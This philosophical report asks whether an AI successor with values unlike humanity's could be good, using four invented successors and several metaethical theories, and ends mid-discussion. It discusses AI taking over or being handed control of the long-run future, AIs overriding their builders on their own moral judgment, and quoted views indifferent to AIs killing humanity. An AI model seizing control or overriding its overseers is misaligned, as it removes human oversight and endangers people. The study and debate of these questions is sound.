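# Could an AI with values unlike humanity's be a good successor?

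## The question and the four cases used to test it

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a successor is a mind or civilization that takes over from humanity the main say in what happens in the long run. It might be one system or many billions. Humans could survive a succession and live in comfort, but with no real influence over the distant future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes people in that position as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization that something else directs. An AI might seize control, governments might deliberately give it control, or control might shift gradually as AI systems make a growing share of the decisions because they make them better. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, compares this gradual route in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* with the way each generation ends up running what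 its parents ran, without anyone having decided on a transfer. A seizure of power might be a grave wrong in itself, but the dispute is over the separate question of whether the world that followed would be good.

One side claims that a succession can be good only if the successor's values are human-continuous. Values are human-continuous if the successor cares about much the same things as humans do, or if its values developed from ours by steps that humans would endorse. The other side claims that good values would be enough, even if they were unlike ours and did not develop from them.

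The first claim does not require the successor to have a human body or to resemble present-day people. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and that if a catastrophe threatened human extinction, it might be useful to envision a successor able to preserve and pass on that value. Torres (2026), who opposes replacing humanity, describes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* technologists who want "transformed versions" of human beings to take over, such as people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Torres contrasts them with the "AI successionists", whom the news site Vox defined as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong even to align AI with human values. That view is much stronger than the second claim, because someone can believe that a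 successor with foreign values might be good without wanting one or thinking that anyone has a duty to build it.

The two claims disagree about whether only successors with human-continuous values can be good. The first covers every possible successor, so a single good one with values foreign to ours would refute it. One such case is enough to make the second true, but the second could still be of little practical use if such successors were very rare among the ones engineers are likely to produce. Even if the first claim is true, human-continuous values may not be enough to make a successor good, since a tyrant's values are as human as anyone's.

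### The basic terms

A final value is something a mind wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants only because it helps to get something else. A traveler wants a bus ticket so she can make a journey, and wants to make the journey so she can see a friend, but she may want to see the friend for its own sake. Most people want health both for itself and for what it lets them do. If a mind would still want something that no longer led to anything else, it values that thing at least partly for its own sake. A miner looking for ore and a geologist who is simply curious may draw the same map of a mountain range, but only the miner will lose interest once the ore is found.

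In this report, an unaligned AI is one that is not trying to do what the people who built it want. An AI that orders the wrong medicine because it misread a doctor's note is still aligned, because it was trying to do the right thing by its builders. The builders' aims don't have to be good, so an AI that faithfully serves a cruel government is aligned, and one that refuses because it cares about the victims is unaligned. Many writers use the word to mean more than this. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, says that misaligned AIs have "weird and unrecognizably alien values" and that giving one control of the world would be extremely bad. Neither claim follows just from an AI being unaligned in the narrow sense.

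A moral patient is a being whose welfare or interests matter for their own sake. On most views, a dog is a moral patient and a bridge is not. A person who wrecks a bridge may wrong the people who use it, but cannot wrong the bridge. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) name two dangers that AI development should avoid: creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity, and mistreating AI systems that "merit moral consideration in their own right".

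Being a moral patient does not make an AI a good successor, since cruel people are moral patients too. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a 2023 essay written partly with language models, makes this distinction while discussing a question that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed in 2018, "which AIs are good successors?" It separates AIs that can suffer in ways that call for our concern from morally desirable AIs, which it defines as AIs "whose preferences align with human values". Accepting that definition would rule out from the start a desirable AI with values unlike humanity's, so it is safer to leave "desirable" undefined for now.

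Values on reflection are what someone would value after learning more, thinking longer and removing inconsistencies. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of a person about to drink a liquid who would put it down if she knew it was poisoned, and says she already has reason to put it down. Reflection can also change what a person wants for its own sake. Someone who has cared only about the welfare of his compatriots may look for a reason to exclude foreigners, find none, and begin to care about them too. "Human values" can therefore mean the values people have today or the values they would have on reflection, and these may differ greatly.

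### Four invented successors

General discussion of "AI values" tends to bring a single example to mind. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, describes the paperclip maximizer as the most common stereotype of an unaligned AI. The post suggests that this stereotype explains much of why many readers there expect a future run by unaligned AI to have very little value. Its evidence is a Twitter poll, which is weak evidence. Still, a verdict based on one example may depend on some peculiarity of that example, and comparing four examples makes it easier to see which feature matters.

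The paperclip maker wants there to be as many paperclips as possible and wants nothing else for its own sake. It is intelligent and careful, and it understands people well enough to predict and persuade them. It does excellent science and keeps its bargains as long as doing so yields more paperclips than the alternatives. The case leaves open whether it feels anything, because some people's judgment depends on that, but any feelings it has are not part of its aim.

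The strange society consists of billions of conscious beings whose lives go well or badly for them. They love one another, but their attachments have no human counterpart. One kind of bond, for example, takes eleven partners to form, and the partners dissolve it with apparent joy once it is complete. The beings pursue projects over thousands of years. Their arts use media that humans cannot sense, such as slow changes in a magnetic field. A human visitor might learn that a festival was under way without ever seeing what was good about it. The society descends from AI systems, and nobody designed this way of life.

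The unfeeling explorer's achievements could pass for those of a great civilization. It proves theorems, sends telescopes to other stars and builds intricate things that nothing has built before, and it values understanding and building for their own sake. But it has no conscious experience. It feels no satisfaction when it proves a theorem and no disappointment when an experiment fails. This is true by stipulation, so the case sets aside the hard problem of how an observer could establish it about a real machine.

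The reflective moralist tries to work out what is right and then does it, even where humans would dislike its conclusions. It begins with whatever moral ideas it has, perhaps human ones, looks for the reasons behind them, and revises them when the reasons fail. It is modeled on the kind of AI to which Bentham's Bulldog would give most high-stakes decisions. The essay that proposes this distinguishes AIs that roughly mirror human values, with the inconsistencies removed, from AIs that "deeply and carefully philosophize" and then do what they find to be best. The hypothetical moralist meets all of the essay's conditions for a handover: strong evidence that the AI is not hiding other motives, real skill at philosophy, a continuing willingness to change its mind, stable preferences, great intelligence, and a record of good decisions where less was at stake.

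The reflective moralist is broader in one respect than the proposal it is modeled on. Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI to pursue what is objectively best if there is such a thing, and otherwise to settle on a reasonable compromise among human values. The reflective moralist need not have that second instruction, and it may never give human opinions any special standing. Whether its values count as human-continuous then depends on its history. They do if it started from human ideas and changed them only in ways that humans would endorse, however odd the result. A moralist that started from somewhere else could reach the same conclusions without having human-continuous values.

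A real successor would probably be a mixture of these, or something that nobody has imagined.

### Three meanings of "unlike ours"

Suppose a successor's machines reach a distant moon where a few million creatures able to feel pleasure and pain live in an ocean under the ice. The successor's values are "unlike ours", and what happens to the creatures depends on what that phrase means.

Having values unlike humanity's may mean having different tastes. Suppose the successor finds an ocean's glowing creatures tedious, though a human diver would travel for years to see their colors, and delights in the pattern of cracks in the ice. It still believes, as most humans do, that hurting a creature that can feel is wrong without good reason, so it studies the cracks and does the ocean no harm.

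The successor may instead have different moral principles. Suppose it takes the creatures' welfare seriously but accepts totalism, a view many people would reject, on which the welfare value of a population depends only on its total welfare. It might then replace a few million thriving creatures with trillions whose lives are barely worth living, if that raised the total. On a critical-level view, which counts an additional happy life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, the same act could make the moon a worse place than before. Philosophers defend both views, so humans already differ in this way, but the differences matter more when those who hold the views have more power. Bentham's Bulldog reckons that the best world by critical-level standards might contain something like 1 percent of the value that a totalist thinks possible, while the totalist's best world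 might be bad by critical-level standards.

Finally, the phrase may mean that the successor has no morality at all. It gives the creatures' welfare no weight. It drains the ocean if it needs the metals there, but if richer deposits lie elsewhere, it moves on and the creatures survive. The successor that found them dull would also have left them alive, so an onlooker who saw only this visit could not tell the two successors apart. Bentham's Bulldog has the same worry about Earth, that "amoral profit-maximizing AIs" will come to control most of the world's resources.

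The strange society differs from us at least in its tastes, the reflective moralist may come to differ in its principles, and the paperclip maker has no morality. The unfeeling explorer has some aims recognizably like ours, but there is no one there to enjoy them. Two people who argue over whether "alien values" would be a disaster may have different cases in mind. If one dreads the paperclip maker and the other looks forward to the strange society, they may agree about both.

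### Why the question is live, and the order of the questions

In late 2026 the prospect of AI succeeding humanity has moved from philosophy into the news. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, an opinion piece for Time, writes that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. According to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, sources say it is a common view inside the AI company Anthropic that humanity should cede some decision-making power to superintelligent systems, and executives at rival companies have objected in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected that account of his own position the same day; Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic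 processes". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, a survey of the exchange from December 4, finds no stable alternative to handing over control that isn't worse, other than not building superintelligence. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes a smaller group that goes further, and its invitation-only symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Much of this argument is about who should decide, and less of it is about what an AI would do with the future and whether the result would be worth having.

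Answering this question first requires deciding what "good" could mean, if not "good by human values." Some people reply that welcoming strange minds is itself a human value, in which case calling such a successor good may be closer to calling it good by human values than it sounds. The answer also depends on what is being judged, since a successor could be valuable in itself without producing valuable things, or the reverse. To be good, it might need to share nearly all of human value or only a small part.

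One factual question is whether cooperation, curiosity and sociality would arise in any intelligent being or only in creatures with a history like ours. Human values also need scrutiny as a standard, because they might look alien to us if we thought them through fully, and because many people who would distrust an AI successor might feel differently about an extraterrestrial civilization.

The last three questions are practical: how much weight an AI with unintended values deserves, whether anyone can trust values that nobody chose, and how to judge a proposed successor while the other questions remain unsettled.

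## What "good values" could mean apart from human values

If a successor can be good without sharing human values, something else must make it good, and there are four main candidates. A successor might be good because it acts on moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, or because the person judging it would approve of the world it makes after thinking through her own values. It might also be good because it obeys norms that anyone must accept in order to act at all, or because it follows norms that advanced civilizations share.

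### Moral truths

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. By a realist standard, a successor is good if it finds those truths and acts on them, whatever its origin. Two very different civilizations that measure the mass of the electron carefully should get the same result, and a realist expects the same of two civilizations that get ethics right. A successor could therefore have better values than ours, just as it could have better physics.

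The clearest example is hedonism, which holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself. A realist hedonist thinks this was true before anyone believed it. On the simplest version, the value of a future is V = Σᵢ ∫ hᵢ(t) dt, where hᵢ(t) measures how good or bad being i feels at time t. The sum includes every being that feels anything, regardless of species, culture or resemblance to us, so an hour of joy in a machine counts as much as an equally intense hour of joy in a human. If the hedonist is right, a successor that cared only about this sum would have perfect values, though few humans would share them.

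Hedonism appeals to people largely because it is hard to doubt that agony is bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose argument appears in Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, thought we can see that we have a reason to avoid future agony, just as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2, and that we would have this reason even if we did not care about the agony now. But hedonists also hold that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, which many people find hard to accept. It implies that the best use of a galaxy might be to fill it with identical minds in constant bliss, without friendship or knowledge. Hedonists can reply that evolution gave us a taste for friendship and knowledge because they helped our ancestors survive, so the taste is no evidence that they matter in themselves. But evolution also gave us our horror of pain, so the same reasoning would imply that this horror is no evidence that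 pain is bad.

### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street, a philosopher who rejects realism, developed this worry about evolution into a general argument known as the Darwinian Dilemma. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* presents the argument as starting from the claim that natural selection had a tremendous influence on what humans value. A realist then has to say how selection was related to the moral truths. If it was unrelated, it shaped our values without regard to the truth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had landed near it. The realist could instead say that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths. But that is a scientific hypothesis, and it competes with the simpler one that parents who felt they ought to feed their children had more surviving children, whether or not the feeling was correct. Street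 concludes that realists must either admit that they probably know almost nothing about value or give up realism.

In a 2009 paper, Street described "ideally coherent eccentrics", agents whose aims are pointless or horrible but whose values are consistent. One is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to torture people for fun and has no other value that conflicts with this. Others devote themselves to counting blades of grass or clasping their hands. Further thought would not change their aims, because their values are already consistent. The paperclip maker is another such agent, so nobody should expect it to reason its way to better values just because it is intelligent.

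Street compares a realist who trusts her own values to a woman who insists she has won the lottery without having heard the result. If there are a million coherent sets of values and only one is true, anyone who holds one of them seems to have a one-in-a-million chance of being right. In *Moral Lottery*, Chappell (2011) accepts that realists must think themselves lucky but denies that the odds are equal. Lottery tickets have equal odds because the winner is drawn at random, but no draw settled whether pain is bad, so a realist can coherently put nearly all of her confidence in views on which it is. Luck doesn't always undermine a belief, either. A lucky guess is no sign of a good method, but a person can be lucky to have acquired a good method, like someone who narrowly escaped growing up in a cult. Chappell also quotes Parfit, who compares Street to a despot who demands proof that a clock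 is right but forbids any assumptions about the time. Nobody could give that proof, even if the clock were right.

Some eccentrics also look less coherent on closer inspection. Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. Street defends the man, whom she calls Indy, by supposing that on Tuesdays he feels a monk's detachment from pain, so it does not make him suffer. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell answers that Indy is then responding to how pain feels and not to the date. Even in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell from his detachment that it was Tuesday. Chappell separates the feeling from the date by offering Indy a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday, with his mind altered to prevent the detachment, and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering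 after all, and if he picks Tuesday, he looks as irrational as ever. The test works because Indy already cares about his own suffering on other days. It doesn't work on Caligula, who can care about his own pain on every day and still enjoy other people's.

Caligula could borrow the realist's other replies too. He could put nearly all of his confidence in views on which torture is good, and count himself lucky to have such sound judgment. Chappell concedes that the two positions have the same form, but says that Caligula's is simply wrong in substance. He may be right, but this leaves realists without a neutral test. Chappell recommends judging an alien species by what it does. If the aliens are generally sympathetic and care about the welfare of other sentient beings, they are probably on the right track, and if they enjoy gratuitous torture, they are abhorrent. This is sensible, but anyone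 applying this test relies on their own moral judgments. Realists and anti-realists who met the same successor might therefore begin by asking much the same questions. They would differ if the successor passed every test and then told them that they were wrong about something important. A realist has to treat this as possible evidence of her own error, as she would if a better physicist disagreed with her about physics.

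Street's question about evolution has a counterpart for AI. If an AI learned its moral views from human writing and human approval, it has probably inherited any distortions in ours. If it got them some other way, a realist needs a reason to think that process led toward the truth.

### The judge's own values, thought through

Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, but they can still call things good. On one common version, calling a successor good means that it is good by the speaker's own values on reflection. Street's constructivism belongs to this family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes constructivists as holding that normative truths, if there are any, do not rest on facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. In Street's version, which Guardo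 quotes, something is a reason for a person if the judgment that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. On this view, humans have similar reasons because they share a human nature, but the coherent Caligula does not share it and really does have conclusive reasons to torture.

We still do not have to approve of him. Although his values determine what he has reason to do, ours give us excellent reasons to stop him. Likewise, the paperclip maker may be doing what it has most reason to do while making a world that is terrible by the standards of whoever is judging it.

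Let V_J(w) be the value that a judge J would, on reflection, place on a world w, and let w_S be the world that a successor S would bring about. S is good by J's standards if V_J(w_S) is high. Whether S is like J depends instead on how closely V_S, S's own way of valuing worlds, resembles V_J. S might rank most worlds quite differently from J and still bring about one that J thinks wonderful.

This standard is attractive partly because it needs no special faculty for detecting moral facts. It also explains why moral conclusions move people. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, a reply to a recent defense of realism, points out that conclusions about what is good, unlike those of science, ideally lead to action. If "good" means what I would want on reflection, it is unsurprising that I tend to want it.

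Critics object that this standard makes goodness an accident, since torture would have been good if humans had evolved to delight in it. An anti-realist can answer that her values apply to that imagined history too. She condemns torture there, and condemns the people her species would have become, just as someone who values honesty would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to lying. But she cannot show the torturers that they have made a mistake, which realists find intolerable. This matters less than it might seem in a debate about successors, because people can oppose a future in which an AI turns everything into paperclips without first convincing the AI that it is wrong.

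A more serious problem is that V_J depends on the judge J. Reflective judges may differ, so a successor could be good by one judge's standard and bad by another's, with no further fact to settle it. Some writers take the judge to be humanity as a whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, holds that the criterion of improvement lies in human brains. But the same disagreement can then arise among humans.

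### Norms that come with acting at all

Constitutivists hope to answer the eccentrics without appealing to independent moral facts. Enoch (2011), a critic of the approach, describes it in *Shmagency revisited* as an attempt to ground normativity in norms or aims that are constitutive of action and agency, meaning that nothing would count as acting without them. As a rough analogy, someone who moves the pieces around a chessboard with no interest in checkmate isn't playing chess at all.

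The best-known constitutivist is Christine Korsgaard, who develops an argument of Kant's. A person who feels a desire can step back and ask whether to act on it. To act on it, she must treat it as a reason, which she does in light of some idea of who she is, such as a parent or a scientist. She could give up any one role, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reasons left. She must therefore value her capacity to choose ends for reasons, because that capacity is what makes her need such roles. Korsgaard calls this capacity "humanity". She then argues that reasons are never purely private, so anyone who values humanity in herself must value it in everyone who has it.

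Humanity in this sense does not require a human body, so a machine might have it. If Korsgaard is right, others would then have reason to respect the machine, and it would have reason to respect them. As Guardo puts it, Korsgaard, unlike Street, thinks some moral judgments are true from every possible normative point of view. Caligula would therefore be inconsistent, and a successor of any origin would have a reason of its own to respect persons. The hardest step to accept is the last one, from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's, since Caligula seems able to prize his own power of choice and care nothing for anyone else's.

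Suppose the argument works and agents must accept these norms. Enoch imagines someone who replies that he would rather be a "shmagent", a being as similar to an agent as possible but without the features that generate the norms. Enoch argues that the norms have no authority over this person unless he has some reason to be an agent. Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question*, answers that no one could intelligibly ask for such a reason from a standpoint outside agency. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that agency can give agents authoritative reasons to act even if they have no additional reason to be agents, much as a rule of chess binds a player who had no particular reason to take up the game. Leffler still regards the objection as a significant problem.

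The trouble for a successor is that "agency" has a thin sense and a richer one. The paperclip maker is an agent in the thin sense because it has an aim and chooses means to it, and it could hardly stop being one without giving up on paperclips. But thin agency seems to require little more than taking effective means to one's ends. Korsgaard's richer agency, which includes asking whether each desire is a reason, might require a good deal more, but engineers could perhaps build a powerful system that never asked. Even if the paperclip maker did turn out to have a commitment to respecting people, it might not notice this, or might notice and carry on making paperclips.

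### Norms among advanced civilizations

A standard for good values could also come from other minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) uses "cosmic host" for whatever entities' preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. These might include distant civilizations, superintelligent AIs, a deity, or the operators of a computer simulation we live in. Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and would then contain infinitely many advanced civilizations.

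The members of the host might share norms, as nations share the Geneva Conventions. Bostrom suggests that technologically advanced societies might converge on similar values, or that members with different values might bargain. Civilizations too far apart to communicate might still cooperate by predicting each other. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), for example, a civilization cooperates because it expects distant civilizations that reason as it does to make the same choice.

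We would have a prudential reason to respect such norms if the host could affect us. Bostrom also offers moral reasons. First, cosmic norms, or an idealized version of them, might be part of what morality consists of. Second, even if they aren't, respect for others may call for some deference, as it does when everyone else in a sleeping car wants the window open. Third, he asks moral realists why our species, with its "idiosyncratic evolutionary trajectory and troubled history", should be better at finding independent moral truths than a typical member of the host. On this view, humans should try to build a "good cosmic citizen", a superintelligence that keeps the host's norms and pursues its own projects within them.

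The proposal depends on several assumptions, which *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a March 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, sets out one by one. Advanced civilizations would have to be recognizably rational, able to coordinate at least in part, and have stable preferences about the cosmos at large. Some of those preferences would have to be binding on us or at least prudent to follow, and a superintelligence would have to be able to discover them. If any of these assumptions is false, the proposal provides no usable standard. The post also distinguishes norms from domination. If one civilization can impose a rule on the others with almost no effort, the weaker ones may be wise to obey, but the rule is not a shared norm and has much less moral claim on anyone.

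The same author suggests a short list of what the norms might be: keep accurate beliefs, give some weight to every moral patient, put the prevention of extreme suffering first, cooperate with peers in proportion to how closely their choices are linked with yours, and avoid irreversible steps. Even the paperclip maker has use for accurate beliefs and caution, and for cooperation when that serves its goal. It is much harder to see why it would give weight to every moral patient, or worry about anyone's suffering, unless stronger neighbors insisted. The argument from what any rational agent needs therefore gives the least support to the norms that most resemble human ethics.

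Bostrom raises a possibility that is worse for the standard. Civilizations that fail to align their AIs might tend to produce AIs that share the same aim, and such AIs might make up most of the host. If that aim were something like making paperclips, the cosmic norms would be a treaty among paperclip makers. A good cosmic citizen would respect the treaty, and that might be wise, but it is hard to see why it would make the citizen good in any other sense. Numbers and power do not make a norm right unless the members of the host also have some insight into what is right, and in that case the standard is moral truth again, with the host's norms as evidence of it.

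Current AI models show little inclination to favor the cosmic host. In 2026 tests reported in *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, models chose among three answers to each scenario, and almost all least preferred the answer that favored the host. Google's Gemini was the exception. These results are evidence about how training has shaped today's models, but very weak evidence about whether a host exists.

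### An argument that reflection is safe either way

Bentham's Bulldog, responding to people who fear that morally reflective AIs would reach alien conclusions, makes an argument that might mean we don't have to choose among these standards. The argument is that if there are moral truths, we ought to follow them, however alien they look, and if there are none, a philosophically capable AI will find that out and produce only an upgraded version of human values.

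The first half seems hard to dispute, because a true moral claim is by definition about something we should care about. A footnote to the essay makes it safer by setting aside views on which moral facts are little more than facts about how people use moral words. If "moral truths" means only truths that give us deep reasons to act, it is nearly a tautology that we should follow them. The substantive question is whether the AI would find them and act on them. Suppose, for illustration, that moral truths exist and an AI has an 80 percent chance of being able to detect them, an 80 percent chance of reasoning correctly from what it detects, and an 80 percent chance of acting on its conclusions. The chance that all three go right is about 51 percent.

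Bentham's Bulldog proposes that we ask the AI what is objectively valuable, once we have good evidence that it is an excellent philosopher. Commenters at Forethought, which published the essay, object that philosophers disagree about the answers, so nobody could check whether the AI is an excellent philosopher. A partial reply is that humans can often recognize a good argument for a conclusion they did not expect. This reply relies on our own judgment, which Chappell also accepts doing, and that judgment becomes less reliable as the arguments get longer.

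Some people care about particular things rather than "the good, whatever it turns out to be". An environmentalist may love forests and be unmoved to learn that blissful machines would be a better use of the land. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if the facts give her reason to prefer the machines, she ought to change her preferences, and that few people believe in moral facts without caring what they are. The reply is consistent, but even if it is correct and she would be wrong to object, she still loses the forests she loves.

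The second half has a larger gap, because anti-realism does not imply that an AI's reflection begins with human values. Reflection makes a mind's existing values more consistent, so a reflective Caligula would just be a more consistent torturer. The essay's fallback instruction, to seek a compromise among human values, partly addresses this, but then the safety comes from the instruction and the AI's willingness to obey it. An unaligned AI could reflect just as carefully and refine values unlike ours.

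Even an obedient AI would find the task difficult. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that, after reflection, 50 percent of humans would be totalists, 30 percent would hold a person-affecting view, on which there is no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20 percent would hold a critical-level view. The AI would then do what a parliament with seats in those proportions would decide. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that this compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of one optimized for the right values, and that a world nobody steered would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. Such comparisons need a common scale for weighing one theory's gains against another's losses, and no neutral scale exists. The AI also could not wait for an answer about realism. As one of the Forethought readers notes, it would have to pursue both the truth and the compromise until it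 knew which to drop, without knowing how much weight each deserved.

People might also worry that reflection would make an AI's values so coherent that humans no longer recognized them. Bentham's Bulldog answers that if rationality requires coherence, we should want it, and if it doesn't, reflective AIs will see nothing special in it. The second claim doesn't follow, because an AI could want coherent principles for their own sake and then pursue them to conclusions that most humans would reject.

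Finally, the argument leaves out possibilities that lie between its two halves. If Korsgaard is right, an AI should follow norms that are neither facts independent of every agent nor improvements on human values. Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval, has three steps. Claude should follow a true, universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, it should follow a "privileged basin of consensus" that would emerge from the growth of humanity's moral traditions. If there is no such consensus, it should follow the ideals in the guidance itself, refined in ways that people committed to them would endorse. Both fallbacks start from human values, but the reflective moralist does not, so the second half of the argument offers no reassurance about it.

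### What the standards say of the four cases

The table applies the standards to the four invented successors, with hedonism standing in for realism.

| | Hedonist realism | The judge's values on reflection | Korsgaard's norms of agency | Norms of advanced civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maker | Worthless or bad, unless its world happens to contain much more pleasure than pain | Bad for almost any human judge | Bad, because it treats persons as material | Acceptable if it keeps its bargains |
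| Strange society | Good if joy outweighs suffering | Good for any judge who values love and joy in unfamiliar forms | Good if its members respect other agents | Depends on how it treats its neighbors |
| Unfeeling explorer | Neutral in itself | Depends on whether the judge values discovery that nobody experiences | Good if it respects other agents | Acceptable if it cooperates |
| Reflective moralist | Good if it becomes a hedonist, and otherwise only as good as the pleasure it produces | Good if its conclusions fit the judge's own on reflection | Good if it finds the norms and follows them | Doubtful if it thinks the shared norms are wrong |

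A hedonist would judge the paperclip maker by how much pleasure it feels, even though it doesn't care about pleasure. If making paperclips gave it intense pleasure, then on this view a universe of paperclip factories might be one of the best possible futures. Most people find this absurd, and a realist who agrees can say that other things matter besides pleasure. If understanding is one of them, the unfeeling explorer would be a better successor than hedonism implies.

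The results in the last column are stranger. The paperclip maker may pass because it keeps its bargains when doing so serves its goals, while the reflective moralist may fail because it refuses to honor a norm it thinks unjust. This standard measures how safe a successor is to live next to, which is worth knowing, but a civilization can be safe to live next to and still be cruel.

If "good" means good by the judge's own values, the strange society is the most useful case. A human judge would not want to live as its members do and might never understand why anyone would. She can still value love, joy and long projects wherever they occur, as a person who never wants to marry can be glad at a friend's wedding. V_S is then very unlike V_J, but V_J(w_S) is high. Conversely, a human tyrant may share nearly all of the judge's tastes and make a world that she finds horrifying. Whether a successor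 is like us is therefore a separate question from whether it is good by our lights, and a person who rejects moral realism can still hold that a successor with values foreign to ours would be good. Only someone who appeals to moral truth, to the norms of agency or to the norms of other civilizations can claim that a successor is good even though no human judge would approve of it after full reflection.

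## Whether welcoming strange minds is itself a human value

Some cosmopolitans, who are ready to value minds and ways of life very different from their own, would object to judging a successor "by our lights" at all. To them, demanding that the future satisfy human values sounds like an old prejudice applied to a new group.

### The cosmopolitan complaint

The complaint starts from moral history. *Cosmopolitan value* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an Arbital article, describes a recurring pattern in which people find strangers' ways repugnant or confusing, then later come to care about them and learn that the strangers had good things that outsiders had failed to understand. Looking back, we call the change progress. A cosmopolitan accepts in advance that other beings may have valuable lives, even if those lives are hard to understand at first. Anyone who says that a civilization of machines would be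 worthless because it did not share our values seems to be repeating the old mistake.

This inductive argument is a good one. People who refused to value foreigners seldom thought of themselves as prejudiced. They were sure that foreigners felt less or had no real family life. Our confidence that we now draw the line in the right place is therefore weak evidence that we do. We are also especially likely to make mistakes about AI, because its minds would have unfamiliar bodies or none, and because the companies that build them profit if nobody has to consider their interests.

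Prominent technologists have made the complaint more bluntly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares collect some examples in the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asks there whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all, and calls it "really kind of arrogant" to think that our form should last forever. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life. But a cosmopolitan can make the complaint without sharing Sutton's calm about the killing, by holding that an AI that killed everyone had committed a monstrous crime and that the civilization it founded might still be a good one.

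When people widened their circle of moral concern, they mostly found things in the strangers' lives that they already valued, such as friendship, grief and skill. Their beliefs about who had a valuable life changed more than their idea of what made a life valuable. This history gives people a reason to expect value they have overlooked in beings who have lives of their own, but a much weaker reason to expect it in the work of a machine that feels nothing and makes only paperclips.

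### "No free lunch"

Yudkowsky had answered the complaint years earlier, in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines an objector who calls his values provincial and is happy to let the future go its own way, since a galaxy full of agents nothing like us might find their own goals very interesting. Yudkowsky begins by agreeing that he would welcome beings who trade in unimaginable goods and whose life stories he could never understand, and he says this is "what the Future looks like if things go right."

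Yudkowsky then asks what the objector has taken for granted. The beings in the objector's galaxy are sentient and enjoy their lives. They learn, discover and choose, and they don't repeat one experience endlessly. The objector never listed these features because they seemed too obvious to count as preferences. But he would be dismayed by a galaxy of paperclips, so he does have preferences about the future. Yudkowsky argues that trying to be cosmopolitan removes only the goals that look obviously human, while the others remain and are harder to notice.

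A preference can shape the future only if something holds it and acts on it. If the standard for improvement exists in human brains "alone", as Yudkowsky claims, an AI that values only paperclips will not use that standard, and it will not care whether some possible being would have enjoyed existing.

Yudkowsky sums up the conclusion as "No free lunch". Valuable things appear because a goal system that values them acts to create them, so a wonderful and mysterious universe will not arise by itself once nobody is left who wants one. People who want such a future have to work for it, or make sure that whatever takes over wants it too. He also makes the much stronger claim that losing a single component of human value could ruin the whole future, but the reply to the complaint does not depend on it.

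The "no free lunch" principle is false if taken literally, because natural selection had no goals and still produced creatures who love their children and write music. The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar point in a comment in the LessWrong thread *What is human morals and metamorals?*, asking whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been very lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that it was a "moral miracle" that isn't really a miracle, because we judge evolution's path by the values it gave us. That explains why the path looks fortunate to us. It also implies that creatures from a different path would feel just as fortunate, and it leaves open whether we would find much to value in their world. The principle is easier to defend as a claim about reliability. A process that doesn't aim at good things can still produce them, but nobody should count on it, especially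 if a powerful agent is using the same resources for something else.

### What Soares wants

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares (2023) distinguishes between two kinds of human desire. Some are selfish, such as his own preference for vanilla ice cream over chocolate. Others are broad and inclusive, such as the wish that everyone should have ice cream they enjoy and that alien minds should get their alien satisfactions. Soares wants AIs to have the inclusive desires. He thinks many of his disagreements come from critics misunderstanding him as demanding AIs that like vanilla, and that these critics assume any smart mind will acquire the inclusive desires.

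Two parables illustrate that welcoming strange minds may be a human value that other sentient beings don't share. In the first, humans meet the Ant Queen's Horde, whose drones explain that they would love to murder the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but will trade because the humans are too powerful. The humans ask whether it isn't in the nature of sentient life to respect all other sentient life. "No", the drones reply, "that's a you thing". The ant queen is sentient, but the humans' goodwill gives her no reason to wish them well.

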